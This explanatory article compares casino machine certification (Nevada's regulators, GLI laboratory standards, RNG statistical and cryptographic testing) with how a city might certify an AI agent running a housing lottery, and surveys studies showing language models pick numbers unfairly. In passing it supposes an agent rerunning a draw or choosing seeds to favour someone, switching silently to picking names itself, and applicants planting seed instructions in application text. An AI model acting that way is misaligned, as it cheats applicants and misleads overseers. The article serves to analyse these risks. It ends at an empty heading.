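# Casino Gaming Oversight as a Model for Certifying AI Systems That Control Chance

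## How casino regulators oversee machines that decide by chance

Casino gaming oversight is the licensing, testing, approval and inspection through which governments control gambling businesses and their machines. A modern slot machine is a computer that takes a bet, produces an unpredictable number and turns that number into a win or a loss. The player cannot see how the machine works, and a single result reveals almost nothing about the odds. Regulators therefore examine each type of machine before the public plays it and keep checking it afterwards. Software also decides outcomes by chance outside casinos, and this can now be done by an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as code or databases. A person who enters a draw run by an agent similarly cannot see how it works and can learn little about the odds from one result. The question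 is whether the casino procedure could also certify such agents.

### The commission, the board and the laboratories

Nevada has the largest commercial casino market in the United States, with 149,367 slot machines in June 2025. The state splits oversight between two public bodies. The Nevada Gaming Control Board, created in 1955, has three full-time members and 400 budgeted staff positions. It investigates applicants, reviews technology, audits casinos and sends agents onto the gaming floor. The Nevada Gaming Commission, created in 1959, has five part-time members, who adopt the regulations and have the final say on licences. The governor appoints the members of both bodies, and none of them may hold a direct financial interest in gambling while in office. In disciplinary cases, the Board acts as prosecutor and the Commission as judge, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Informational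 Report* (2026). Under *NRS 463.220*, as published by Public.Law, the Commission can grant an application that the Board wants refused only if every member present votes for it.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission both investigates licensees and decides whether to penalise them. Parliament established it under the Gambling Act 2005, and it also grants licences and sets technical standards. A British company can appeal to an outside tribunal only after the Commission has ruled, whereas a company in Nevada can argue its case before a second body before any penalty is imposed.

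Both systems rely on independent testing laboratories, private companies that a regulator accepts to test and certify gaming equipment. A laboratory certifies a product by formally stating that a particular version meets a written standard. Regulators want this help because their own staff have many products to review. In Nevada, the Board's Technology Division has six engineers, four auditors and five technicians, who review about 2,000 new or modified devices and pieces of related equipment a year, or roughly 133 per person. They must also inspect the machines already in use.

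Nevada has recently come to rely more on private testing laboratories. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Updated Submission Standards and Forms* (2026), a notice issued in March, stopped requiring manufacturers to send the Board their source code (the program as programmers wrote it) or copies of the finished software. Manufacturers now cite the number of the laboratory's certificate instead. The change is part of a revision of 43 sets of rules, which the Board described as complete in *Nevada Gaming Regulators Complete Modernization Initiative* (2026). For an ordinary new slot machine, the people who read the code mostly work for a private laboratory, and the state's confidence in the machine depends on their work.

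### One machine from licence to casino floor

A company that wants to sell a new slot machine in Nevada first needs a manufacturer's licence, because under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new gaming device. The Board investigates the company's finances and the personal backgrounds of the people behind it before anyone considers the product.

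The machine then goes to a laboratory. In *Submit new software*, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a testing company that has worked in the field since 1989, asks manufacturers for the complete source code, the payback calculations, the reel listings and pay tables, and either a test program for the random number generator or proof that a regulator has already approved it. The laboratory tests the randomness statistically and works through the odds. It must also confirm that the code it read is the code the machine will run. For online gambling systems, GLI's *GLI-19* (2026), a draft standard that regulators may adopt in whole or in part, requires the laboratory to compile the source code (translate it into a runnable program). The result must be identical to the submitted product. In Nevada, the laboratory signs its findings under penalty of perjury.

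The Nevada Gaming Control Board receives an application only after this. Its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) call for a deposit of at least $13,000, against which the Board charges $200 an hour for its review. The manufacturer supplies a report stating how the machine meets each relevant rule. It also supplies the mathematics of every pay table, pictures of what the player will see, and a technical explanation of the machine, again under penalty of perjury.

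A field trial usually follows. The Board's Chair can have the machine tested in a working casino for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90 days. During the trial, the manufacturer may not change the machine without the Chair's written permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. The Chair can waive the trial if a regulator with materially similar standards has approved the machine and a casino under that regulator has offered at least ten of them to the public for at least 30 days. A faster route, New Innovation Beta, lets the public play a machine before any laboratory has certified it. The casino must tell players that the product is unfinished, and the manufacturer still needs the certificate before final approval.

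After evaluating the machine, the Board's staff write an explanation of how it operates, without recommending for or against approval. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct the explanation and swear to its accuracy. In most cases the Chair then approves the machine alone, but may refer a difficult one to the full Board and the Commission. The sworn explanation gives the regulator something to enforce, because the Chair may later revoke approval if the machine "does not operate in the manner certified by the manufacturer".

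Supervision continues after a machine is approved. A casino may not alter an approved machine, and the manufacturer needs written permission before it changes the control program, the software that determines, evaluates and pays the result of a wager. A manufacturer that learns its machine no longer meets the rules must report this within three business days. The Board's technology staff visit every licensed location at least once every three years, and its auditors examine each of the largest casinos about once every two to three years, with surprise or covert observations in between. Much of the audit work concerns money owed to the state, which takes 6.75 percent of a casino's monthly gambling revenue above $134,000. The main purposes of an audit are to confirm that the casino reported its revenue properly and followed the gaming laws, though it might also expose a rigged machine.

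If something is wrong, the Chair can revoke the machine's approval. The revocation stands while the manufacturer appeals to the Board, then to the Commission and then to the courts. The Commission can separately fine the company or limit, suspend or revoke its licence.

### What the machine pays back

Return to player (RTP) is the share of all money wagered that a game pays back in the long run. Hold is the share the house keeps, or one minus RTP. An invented game shows how both follow from the rules. Each play costs $1, and the machine picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, with each number equally likely.

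| Number drawn | Prize | Total paid if each number comes up once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 2 to 11 | $20 | $200 |
| 12 to 111 | $5 | $500 |
| 112 to 1,000 | nothing | $0 |

One thousand plays cost $1,000, and the machine would pay out $900 if every number came up once, so the RTP is 90 percent and the hold is 10 percent. The chance of winning a prize is a separate figure, 11.1 percent, because only 111 of the 1,000 numbers win.

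Actual payback varies from the theoretical figure. In 1,000 plays of this game, the $200 prize fails to appear about 37 percent of the time, and in those runs the machine pays back only about 70 percent on average. Nevada requires an RTP of at least 75 percent for every wager a machine offers, but the Nevada Gaming Commission applies that minimum to the theoretical percentage, so a week of low payouts does not breach the rule. The same regulation forbids a machine to change any of its functions according to how much money it has kept, so it cannot make up for a week of low payouts, and after paying a jackpot it must offer the next player the same odds as before.

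### Four parts of a system that controls chance

The invented game has a random number generator (RNG), the software or device that produces the unpredictable numbers, and a table that turns those numbers into prizes. The Commission lists the two separately in its definition of a control program. A tester can examine four things in any system that controls chance: the RNG, the table, what the player sees, and which software is actually running.

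The Nevada Gaming Commission defines randomness as "the observed unpredictability and absence of pattern" in a set of events with "definite probabilities of occurrence". The word "observed" means that the definition concerns what someone can detect in the results, so a random number generator that is pure software and follows a fixed procedure can still qualify. The probabilities don't have to be equal. A jackpot with a one-in-a-million chance is as random as a coin toss, provided that its probability is definite and nobody can tell when it will come.

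The mapping is the rule that turns a random number into an outcome, such as a reel position or a prize. Suppose a programmer changes the invented game's mapping so that only 40 numbers pay $5, down from 100. The RTP drops from 90 percent to 60 percent, well below Nevada's minimum. The RNG still produces the same numbers and passes the same tests, so passing them is no evidence about the odds.

The player learns the outcome, the final result of the wager, only through a screen or a set of reels. Nevada requires the machine to show the rules, prizes and outcome accurately and without misleading the player. The definition of a control program excludes graphics, sound and animation unless the player needs them to understand the game or its outcome. This distinction is not always easy to make, and disputes over near misses, which are losing results displayed to look close to a win, depend on it.

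**The running version.** A certificate covers the version that the laboratory examined. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to check at every power-up that its software is an authentic copy of the approved components, and to refuse to play if the check fails. This text took effect on 13 March 2026, according to the Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026). Without such a check, good findings on the other three parts might not apply to the machine in the casino.

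### AI agents and a draw for 200 flats

An AI agent controls chance when its actions affect who wins, how likely each person is to win, or what people learn about the result. For example, a city with 200 flats to let and 5,000 eligible applicants might use an AI agent to run the draw. Each applicant should have the same 4 percent chance of getting a flat.

Nobody stakes money, so the draw has no RTP or hold, and the figure to check is each applicant's 4 percent chance of winning. A fair draw must also make every possible group of 200 applicants equally likely to be chosen. If the agent cut the list into 25 fixed blocks of 200 people and chose one block at random, each applicant would still have a 4 percent chance, but everyone in a block would win or lose together. A family could then improve its chance of getting at least one flat by spreading its members across blocks.

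A lottery run by an AI agent has the same four parts. The random source supplies the unpredictable numbers. The mapping includes both the numbered list of applicants and the rule for choosing from it, and a mistake in either changes the odds. Someone whose name appears twice has an almost 8 percent chance of being chosen. If the agent wrongly removes 1,000 eligible people, their chance falls to zero and everyone else's rises to 5 percent. The display consists of the published list of winners and the letters to applicants. The running version includes the AI model, its instructions, and the tools and data it can access, which is much more than the fixed program in a slot machine.

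How much of this a tester has to worry about depends on the agent's job, and four jobs are worth separating.

An agent that *calls an RNG* runs code that obtains the random numbers and selects the winners. This arrangement is closest to a slot machine, since a laboratory could test the RNG and the selection code by familiar methods. But the agent still prepares the list, decides when to run the code and reports the result. It could run the draw twice and keep the second result, and each draw would look random on its own.

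An agent that *picks by itself* writes out 200 names without choosing an RNG to select them. If it is a language model, an AI model that produces text piece by piece from learned probabilities, those probabilities take the place of both the random source and the mapping, so the tester has no separate generator to take out and examine. Nevada's rules for gaming devices would fit such an agent poorly. They allow chance, the player's skill or a mixture of the two to determine an outcome, and if a model tended to favour certain kinds of name, that tendency would be neither chance nor the player's skill.

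An agent that *sets the odds* may have no part in the draw itself. The city might ask it to give extra weight to families in overcrowded homes, and ordinary software would then use those weights to draw the winners. Even if the random source worked perfectly, there could be a dispute about why one family had a 6 percent chance and another had 3 percent.

An agent that *only announces the result* receives 200 names from other software and notifies the applicants. It doesn't influence the selection, but an applicant who gets a wrong letter may still lose the flat, at least until someone checks the letters against the original list.

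One agent can do several of these jobs and switch between them without anyone intending it. Suppose the city instructs the agent to call an RNG, but the code tool fails halfway through the task. The agent might then pick 200 names itself, and the applicants would receive the same letters as if the RNG had worked.

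## Testing the source of random numbers

Under Gaming Laboratories International's rules, if a game takes its numbers from a random number generator (RNG) that runs separately, and that RNG or the connection to it fails, the game must stop or otherwise react correctly unless a backup RNG takes over. In the city's lottery, an agent whose code tool failed would have to halt the draw. It could not pick the 200 names itself unless its language model had passed the tests for an RNG.

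The rule comes from chapter 5 of GLI-19, the company's standard for online gambling systems. The chapter sets out what a laboratory checks before it certifies an RNG. On 7 July, GLI (2026) issued a draft of version 4.0 for public comment, but it does not seem to have published a final text by early December. The latest final version is 3.0, from July 2020. The laboratory's procedure is much the same in both versions, but their provisions on attackers and monitoring differ.

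Ontario's gaming regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), publishes its own rules for random number generators (RNGs). *Gaming Device Control Programs* covers machines in casinos. For online games, *Game integrity* requires that either AGCO's Registrar approve the RNG or a registered laboratory certify it.

### Reading the code

The laboratory reads all the code critical to selecting the outcome, including the algorithm that produces the numbers, the scaling that fits them to the range a game needs, and any shuffling. Reviewers compare the code with published references where these exist. They look for bias, programming errors, malicious code and undisclosed switches that could influence the results.

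The laboratory also compares its own compiled copy of the code with the manufacturer's. Under GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020), it can do this with digital signatures, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. It checks the RNG, the game, and the test program that extracts numbers for statistical analysis. Without checking the test program, a manufacturer could supply good numbers from a test program that worked differently from the game.

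The laboratory's conclusion covers only the RNG whose signature appears in the report. The manufacturer must submit the RNG again if it changes the code, moves it to a different microprocessor or needs numbers outside the range already tested. GLI's *RNG Questionnaire Form* (2021) asks whether the RNG's code can be separated from the game's code so that the laboratory can compile and sign it separately.

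Ontario's reviewers must follow the code from the RNG call to the final outcome and confirm that nothing along the way alters or bypasses the result. In the housing lottery, such a review would catch a script that drew 200 names properly and then swapped one of them. AGCO accepts reviews by an accredited laboratory or by people the supplier authorises, who need not be outsiders as long as they had no direct part in developing the device.

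An AI agent that calls an RNG might write a new selection script for each draw. GLI wants source code that is "final and no longer in test or development", and a script the agent has not yet written cannot meet that condition. The city could instead give the agent a selection tool that it can run but not edit. A laboratory could then review the tool by the usual methods.

### Testing the final numbers

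The laboratory applies its statistical tests to the numbers after scaling and shuffling, because a faulty conversion can spoil good numbers. Suppose the city's RNG produces whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, all equally likely. The script divides each number by 5,000 and uses the remainder to pick an applicant. The range contains 13 full sets of 5,000 numbers, with 536 left over. The first 536 people on the list therefore have 14 numbers each, and everyone else has 13, so those at the top are almost 8 percent more likely to be chosen on each pick. The usual remedy, which the draft standard permits, is to discard any number from 65,000 upwards and draw again.

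A chi-square test checks whether each outcome appears about as often as it should. For every outcome, the tester takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The statistic is the sum of the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A hypothetical machine has ten outcomes that should be equally likely. In 1,000 draws, one outcome appears 140 times and the other nine share the remaining 860 equally. The table compares this with 10,000 draws in the same proportions.

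| | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count for each outcome | 100 | 1,000 |
| Count for the favoured outcome | 140 | 1,400 |
| Average count for the other nine | 95.6 | 955.6 |
| Favoured outcome's part of the statistic | 16.0 | 160.0 |
| Other nine outcomes' part, combined | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| Chi-square statistic | 17.8 | 177.8 |

With ten outcomes, a fair machine produces a statistic above 21.67 only 1 percent of the time, so a tester working at the 99 percent confidence level uses that figure as the critical value. If one outcome appears 40 percent too often, the machine passes after 1,000 draws but fails by a wide margin after 10,000.

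The Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) standard sets the 99 percent confidence level, and AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)* has a similar requirement. TU Graz's *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022) distinguishes a type I error, in which the test rejects a random sequence, from a type II error, in which it accepts one that isn't random. The 99 percent level limits only type I errors, to a 1 percent chance. The chance of a type II error depends on the size of the bias and the amount of data. If the favoured outcome's true probability were 14 percent, the machine would pass roughly a third of the time with 1,000 draws and almost never with 10,000. GLI therefore requires enough data to detect significant deviations "with high frequency".

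Laboratories usually run several tests, and the draft lists seven that they may choose from. If a laboratory ran all seven independently at the 99 percent level, about 7 percent of fair generators would fail at least one. The standard avoids this by applying the 99 percent level to the tests collectively, so each individual test has to be more lenient.

Testing can require very large amounts of data. For a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, GLI asks for 51 million draws, or 255 million numbers. A chi-square test on that much data would almost always detect a single number that came up half a percent too often. Collecting the data can take from hours to months.

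The city's lottery produces only one list of 200 winners, which shows very little about the chances of the 5,000 applicants. The laboratory would have to test the selection tool beforehand by running it on a mock list. In 10,000 practice draws, each applicant on that list should win about 400 times.

### Independence and missing outcomes

A machine that counted from 1 to 10 and then started again would get a perfect chi-square score of zero, because every outcome would appear equally often, but anyone watching could predict the next number. The standard therefore requires that the numbers in one draw give no information about those in a later draw. A serial correlation test compares numbers with those that came before them, and a runs test can look for stretches of rising or falling values that are too long or too short. AGCO also forbids the size of a bet, the style of play or a player's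 history from influencing the random source.

Independence also matters within a draw. If the city drew one of 25 fixed blocks of applicants, counting each applicant's wins would not reveal the problem, but comparing pairs of applicants would. In a proper draw, one person's win lowers everyone else's chance from 4 percent to about 3.98 percent, because one fewer flat is available. The standard allows this kind of dependence when the game's design requires it.

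Some outcomes might also be impossible. A software RNG follows a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, but there are about 10³⁶³ ways to choose 200 winners from 5,000 people. If the RNG began each draw from such a seed, almost none of those groups could ever be chosen.

The draft requires every outcome to be possible on every draw, with the appropriate likelihood. Read strictly, this would require the city's random number generator to have more than 1,200 bits of internal state. The requirement is partly meant to stop players from exploiting rare results. If only a few internal states can produce a certain jackpot, a player who sees it might work out the state and predict the games that follow. No practical number of test draws would reveal that most groups of winners could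 never be drawn, and in version 3.0 Gaming Laboratories International assigns this check to code reviewers.

### Physical devices

The results of a roulette wheel, card shuffler or ball machine depend on physical details such as the weight of a ball and the wear on a bearing, and no algorithm fully determines them. The main evidence therefore has to come from watching the device work. Even the type of card matters, so a laboratory's certificate for a shuffler with plastic cards does not cover the same shuffler with paper ones.

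Gaming Laboratories International requires the laboratory to record at least 10,000 outcomes in conditions similar to normal use. During this period, the laboratory must follow the supplier's recommendations for setting up the device and for servicing or replacing its parts. A regulator may accept a smaller sample where collection is impractical, but the laboratory must then state the statistical limitations in its report.

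As the chi-square example shows, 1,000 outcomes can leave a large bias undetected. Even 10,000 can leave a small one undetected. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets that pays 35 to 1, a pocket that comes up 2.8 percent more often than it should wipes out the house's advantage against anyone who bets on it. In 10,000 spins, the ball would land there about 278 times instead of 270, which is well within normal variation. The standard includes no derivation of the 10,000 figure, which looks like a compromise between the value of more data and the time it takes to spin a wheel.

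### Why statistical tests cannot show unpredictability

Numbers can be statistically random, meaning that they show no detectable pattern, and still be predictable to someone who knows their source. In 1947, the research organisation RAND generated tables of random digits. A slot machine that read its numbers from those tables could pass statistical tests, but a player with a copy would know every result in advance.

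Computer algorithms can have the same weakness. In *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, Saarinen examined a set of 15 tests from the US standards agency NIST and the example generators in the same document. The generators pass the tests, but none is suitable for modern cryptography. One squares its last number, divides by a fixed 512-bit number and outputs the remainder, so anyone who sees one output can calculate the next. The tests do not seem to detect even the bias in the first bit of each output.

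A good algorithm can be just as predictable if someone chooses its seed badly. Saarinen points out that standard encryption algorithms pass these tests even without a secret seed. If a programmer always used zero as the seed, the output would look random, but anyone who knew the seed could reproduce it. A reviewer could find the problem by reading the code. Nevada's definition of randomness refers to "observed unpredictability", and generators like these look unpredictable only to an observer who doesn't know how they work.

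*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), which describes the NIST tests, warned that statistical testing could not replace cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic systems. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and reject the use of the tests for assessing cryptographic random number generators. Saarinen had wanted the agency to withdraw it altogether, because passing results gave people false confidence in insecure systems.

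Statistical tests still have a use in gambling and lotteries despite this criticism. The scaling mistake would favour the first 536 applicants even with an unbreakable RNG, and practice draws could reveal it if a reviewer missed it. For errors in the algorithm itself, Saarinen recommends a more direct check: feeding in chosen inputs and comparing the results with known correct answers.

Laboratories combine statistical tests with inspection of the source code. GLI relied on both when it reported, in its *Certificate of Integrity* for the online gambling company TSG Interactive, that the company's random number generator produces "unpredictable and statistically random sequences". The finding covers only the hardware and software that GLI examined.

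### Seeds and attackers

The GLI standard requires any RNG that determines outcomes to be cryptographically strong, meaning it can resist an intelligent attacker who has modern computers and may have read the source code. The draft also lets a regulator accept an RNG "of similar strength" in a particular case, an exception that version 3.0 lacks. If the attacker knows the algorithm, security depends on keeping the seed and the generator's internal state secret.

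Version 3.0 forbids manufacturers from seeding an RNG from the time alone. Suppose the city used the time in milliseconds, and everyone knew the hour in which the draw took place. There would be only 3.6 million possible seeds. After the first three names were drawn, a computer could try every seed, almost certainly identify the right one, and predict the remaining winners. The draft drops the explicit ban but still requires that nobody can calculate or reasonably estimate the RNG's state after seeding. It allows manufacturers to combine timestamps with other information, such as details unique to a server.

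Two machines that start from the same seed would produce the same results, so the standard also forbids separate copies of an RNG from following the same sequence. US federal rules for Class II gaming, which covers bingo and similar games on tribal land, treat this as a separate requirement from unpredictability. The rules, as published on FindLaw, require operators to ensure unpredictability by reseeding the RNG or cycling it continuously. With continuous cycling, the RNG keeps producing numbers between games, so the result depends on exactly when someone plays.

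Someone who can choose the seed can rig the draw without breaking the RNG. Each applicant for a flat wins with 1 seed in 25, so an official or an AI agent would need to try about 25 seeds on average to find one that favoured a particular person. The resulting list would still look random. Certifying the RNG does not prevent this if the agent can control the seed or repeat the draw. One remedy is to commit to a seed in advance so that participants can verify the draw themselves, and the draft includes rules for such schemes.

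The standard requires an RNG to resist three attacks. One is a *direct cryptanalytic attack*, in which someone studies past numbers to predict future ones. A recognised cryptographic algorithm, used properly, should make this infeasible.

The draft defines a *known input attack* as manipulating what goes into the RNG until its internal state is known. An AI agent that reads applications might be exposed to this attack in a new way, because an applicant could hide an instruction about the seed in the text. Version 3.0 uses the same name for a different problem, estimating the RNG's state after the initial seeding. A certificate that reports resistance to known input attacks could therefore mean different things under the two editions.

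A *state compromise extension attack* begins after someone has learned the RNG's internal state. The RNG can limit the damage by mixing in entropy, which is unpredictable data from an outside source such as electrical noise. Version 3.0 requires every RNG to do this periodically, while the draft requires it only where necessary.

Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, also requires software RNGs to take in outside entropy periodically, and it wants prediction to be "computationally impossible" even for someone with the initial state. No fixed procedure can meet the second condition if it is taken literally, since anyone with the state can run the procedure and get the same numbers. The condition makes sense only once fresh entropy has changed the state.

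### Monitoring and new discoveries

An RNG that passes laboratory tests may deteriorate later, especially if it relies on hardware. In version 3.0 of its standard, Gaming Laboratories International requires continuing statistical tests of hardware generators, and the monitoring process must disable play when it detects a malfunction or deterioration. AGCO similarly requires gaming devices to detect statistical evidence of a faulty RNG and alert the operator.

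Under the 2026 draft, by contrast, a simple check that the hardware is accessible and functioning can be enough. The draft advises against ongoing statistical tests unless the supplier specifies them, on the grounds that no threshold would catch real faults without also causing too many false alarms. For example, if a casino tested each of its 1,000 machines once an hour at the 99 percent level, it would get about ten false alarms an hour even if every machine were fair. Ontario's rule seems more practical because alerting the operator is less disruptive than stopping the game, though someone still has to investigate each alert.

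A cryptographic discovery can make all copies of an RNG easier to predict at once without changing their output, so monitoring the output would not reveal the weakness. For this reason, Gaming Laboratories International says that laboratories must re-evaluate cryptographic strength as computing and research advance, but it leaves the timing to regulators.

NIST's approved software generators use hash functions and block ciphers, two common cryptographic tools. In *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* (2025), NIST began revising the standard for these generators to reflect new research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. The attack did not affect any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found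 mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so a gaming regulator cannot tell from the statement whether any certified RNG needs to be re-examined.

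## When a language model makes the draw itself

A language model that writes out the winners itself usually doesn't give every applicant an equal chance, which even an RNG with a cryptographic weakness can do. The model produces text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. These learned probabilities don't necessarily match the odds that someone asks for.

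Suppose a person asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and the model gives "7" a probability of 90 percent and splits the rest evenly among the other nine numbers. Even if the software uses a perfect RNG to pick the token, it will return 7 about nine times out of ten. The fault lies in how the model's probabilities map random numbers to answers, so a better RNG cannot fix it.

Coronado-Blázquez (2025) points out that a language model treats "2" as a token like "+" or "horse", without regard to its mathematical meaning. The model therefore picks up habits from its training text, including people's fondness for certain numbers. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make this worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that it creates and sharpens preferences for particular numbers.

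Many models have a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, a temperature of 2 would cut the chance of a 7 from 90 to 50 percent, which is still five times the fair figure. It would also make the model more likely to write something other than a number.

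### Eleven models and 15 distributions

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions. A distribution specifies how likely each possible value is. The simplest was uniform, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Others included the bell curve, a weighted coin that should land on one side 70 percent of the time, and several distributions with rare but extreme values. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout.

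Each model supplied 1,000 numbers per distribution in one long answer, and another 1,000 in separate requests with no memory of earlier ones. For distributions with separate outcomes, such as the coin, the researchers used a chi-square test. For the rest, they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare the model's numbers with 1,000 from standard statistical software. The KS statistic is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of the two sets that lie at or below that value. A model failed if a fair generator would produce such a poor match less than 1 percent of the time, the same threshold gaming laboratories use.

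When the models made all their draws in one long answer, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions, or 7 percent. Zhao and colleagues published this figure at the ACL 2026 conference in July; an earlier version of their paper gave 13 percent. GPT-4o did best with six passes, and three models had none. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the weighted coin.

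A housing lottery needs only the uniform distribution, so the median understates how well some models might do. Six of the 11 models passed the uniform test when they wrote one long answer, but none passed with separate requests. In a long answer, the model can fill gaps left by the numbers it has already written, which makes the totals more even but also makes each number depend on the ones before it.

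Sutej Singh found this problem in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The study used two ranges, 1 to 10 and 0 to 255, and collected eight runs of 125 numbers for each combination of model, range and method. When the models wrote all the numbers at once, the results passed tests of uniformity but failed every test of independence. When they gave one number at a time, both models settled on 173 in the large range and 7 in the small one, where Claude answered 7 every time.

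If an agent wrote out 200 winners in one long answer, it would have few earlier names to balance the first picks against. Those picks would be closer to answers to separate requests, and the same applicants might come first whenever anyone repeated the draw. Making the answer longer does not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues tried different sample sizes with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and the error in long answers grew once the models had to write more than 1,000 numbers. Changing the temperature did not make GPT-4o or Gemma 3 reliable. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4o's long answers for three of the distributions were too garbled to read.

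### Answer positions and demographic targets

The same study tested random choices inside ordinary writing tasks. Six models each wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in separate requests, with instructions to spread the correct answer evenly over positions A to D, so each position should have held about 25 percent of the correct answers.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 46.8% | 35.1% | 5.5% |
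| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.9% | 28.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 35.6% | 31.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.6% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5% | 27.7% | 54.6% | 13.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to a fair draw, with a chi-square statistic of 105. A fair process with four outcomes would produce a statistic above 11.3 only 1 percent of the time. A student who knew nothing about medicine could score almost 55 percent on GPT-OSS-120B's questions by always answering C.

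The models also wrote descriptions of people for an image generator, and the instructions gave target percentages based on US census data. GPT-4o made 75 percent of the people male, against a target of 49.5 percent, while Llama 4 Scout made 97 percent female. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20 percent. In case handling all four attributes at once had been too hard, the researchers then tested five models on gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour separately. The models passed only one of those 20 tests.

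These results matter for a housing draw because applicants' names often suggest their gender or ethnicity. A model that picked winners from a list of names might favour some groups without anyone asking it to. The experiments do not show which groups it would favour, because inventing a person is a different task from choosing a real one, and the models differed on gender even when inventing people.

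### Newer models

Zhao and colleagues present their findings as evidence about current models, not as proof that no future model could sample fairly. But models from later in 2026 still have the problem. *Bongard* (2026), from September, asked eight chat models 18 questions about fair chances, 40 times each. Four models, Grok 4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, called heads on every coin toss. For a ten-sided die, seven of the eight gave 7 in at least 95 percent of their answers. Forty answers with that share of 7s would produce a chi-square statistic above 300, compared with a critical value of 21.67 for ten outcomes.

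*Bongard* promotes its own rival model, which assigns heads and tails a probability of 0.500 each. This is a reason to treat the paper's numbers with some caution, but they are close to Singh's. The rival model also gives only the odds, so something else would still have to toss the coin.

Similarly, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports that models' choices of lottery numbers were concentrated. The study requested six numbers from 1 to 49 and called each model 200 times on 1 September. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

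In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equally good options. They asked each of 200 questions, half of them with images, 50 times. In the worst cases, models picked one option 97 percent of the time when its fair share was 25 percent. On a scale from 0 (the same choice every time) to 1 (perfectly even choices), Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 on the English text questions and 0.18 on the Chinese ones. A city that translated its agent's instructions could therefore change the odds even if the list of applicants stayed the same.

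Zheng and colleagues made the models answer without reasoning first, so an agent allowed to reason might do better. But reasoning does not fully solve the problem. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), whose title gives the main finding, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

### How wording changes the odds

In their master's thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, *Prompting Luck* (2026), Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander replaced the RNG of a simple slot machine with a language model, gpt-oss:20b. The machine had three reels, each numbered 1 to 10, and a fair source would produce a win on 1 percent of spins. The students ran 32 experiments, varying the instructions and using an ordinary RNG in one for comparison.

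When the instructions mentioned that 10 was a lucky number, 10 made up 15.9 percent of the results in one mode of play and 15.3 percent in the other. Without a lucky number, the averages in similar experiments were 1.7 and 8.8 percent. An unrelated mention of 10 o'clock had no significant effect. The wider context had an even larger effect than the lucky number. The model produced 1,029 wins when the instructions explained the game's credits and 11 when they gave no context.

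No casino regulator could certify a payback percentage for such a machine, because the odds would depend on how someone described the game. The thesis used a fairly small model and varied only the operator's instructions. But a housing agent also reads what applicants write, and an applicant who mentioned a lucky number that matched their place on the list might improve their chances. That would be hard to call cheating, and searching the applications for hidden commands would not catch it.

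### Repeated passwords

A language model's choices can also be easy to guess. For its report *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 fresh conversations and got only 30 different ones, one of which appeared 18 times. Popular strength checkers rated a password from the same model as excellent because they assess a password's characters, not how often the model repeats it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced strong patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter.

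The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the finding was unsurprising but a problem, because autonomous agents will be creating accounts. Lotteries would have a similar problem. If the city's agent made up a seed in the same way, an applicant could ask the same model for seeds, try the most common ones and perhaps work out the winners in advance, even if the agent passed its seed to an excellent RNG.

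An agent given a secure tool may not use it. Irregular tested coding agents that could easily have run a standard password generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex used a secure generator only some of the time, even at its highest reasoning setting.

### Could better instructions fix the model?

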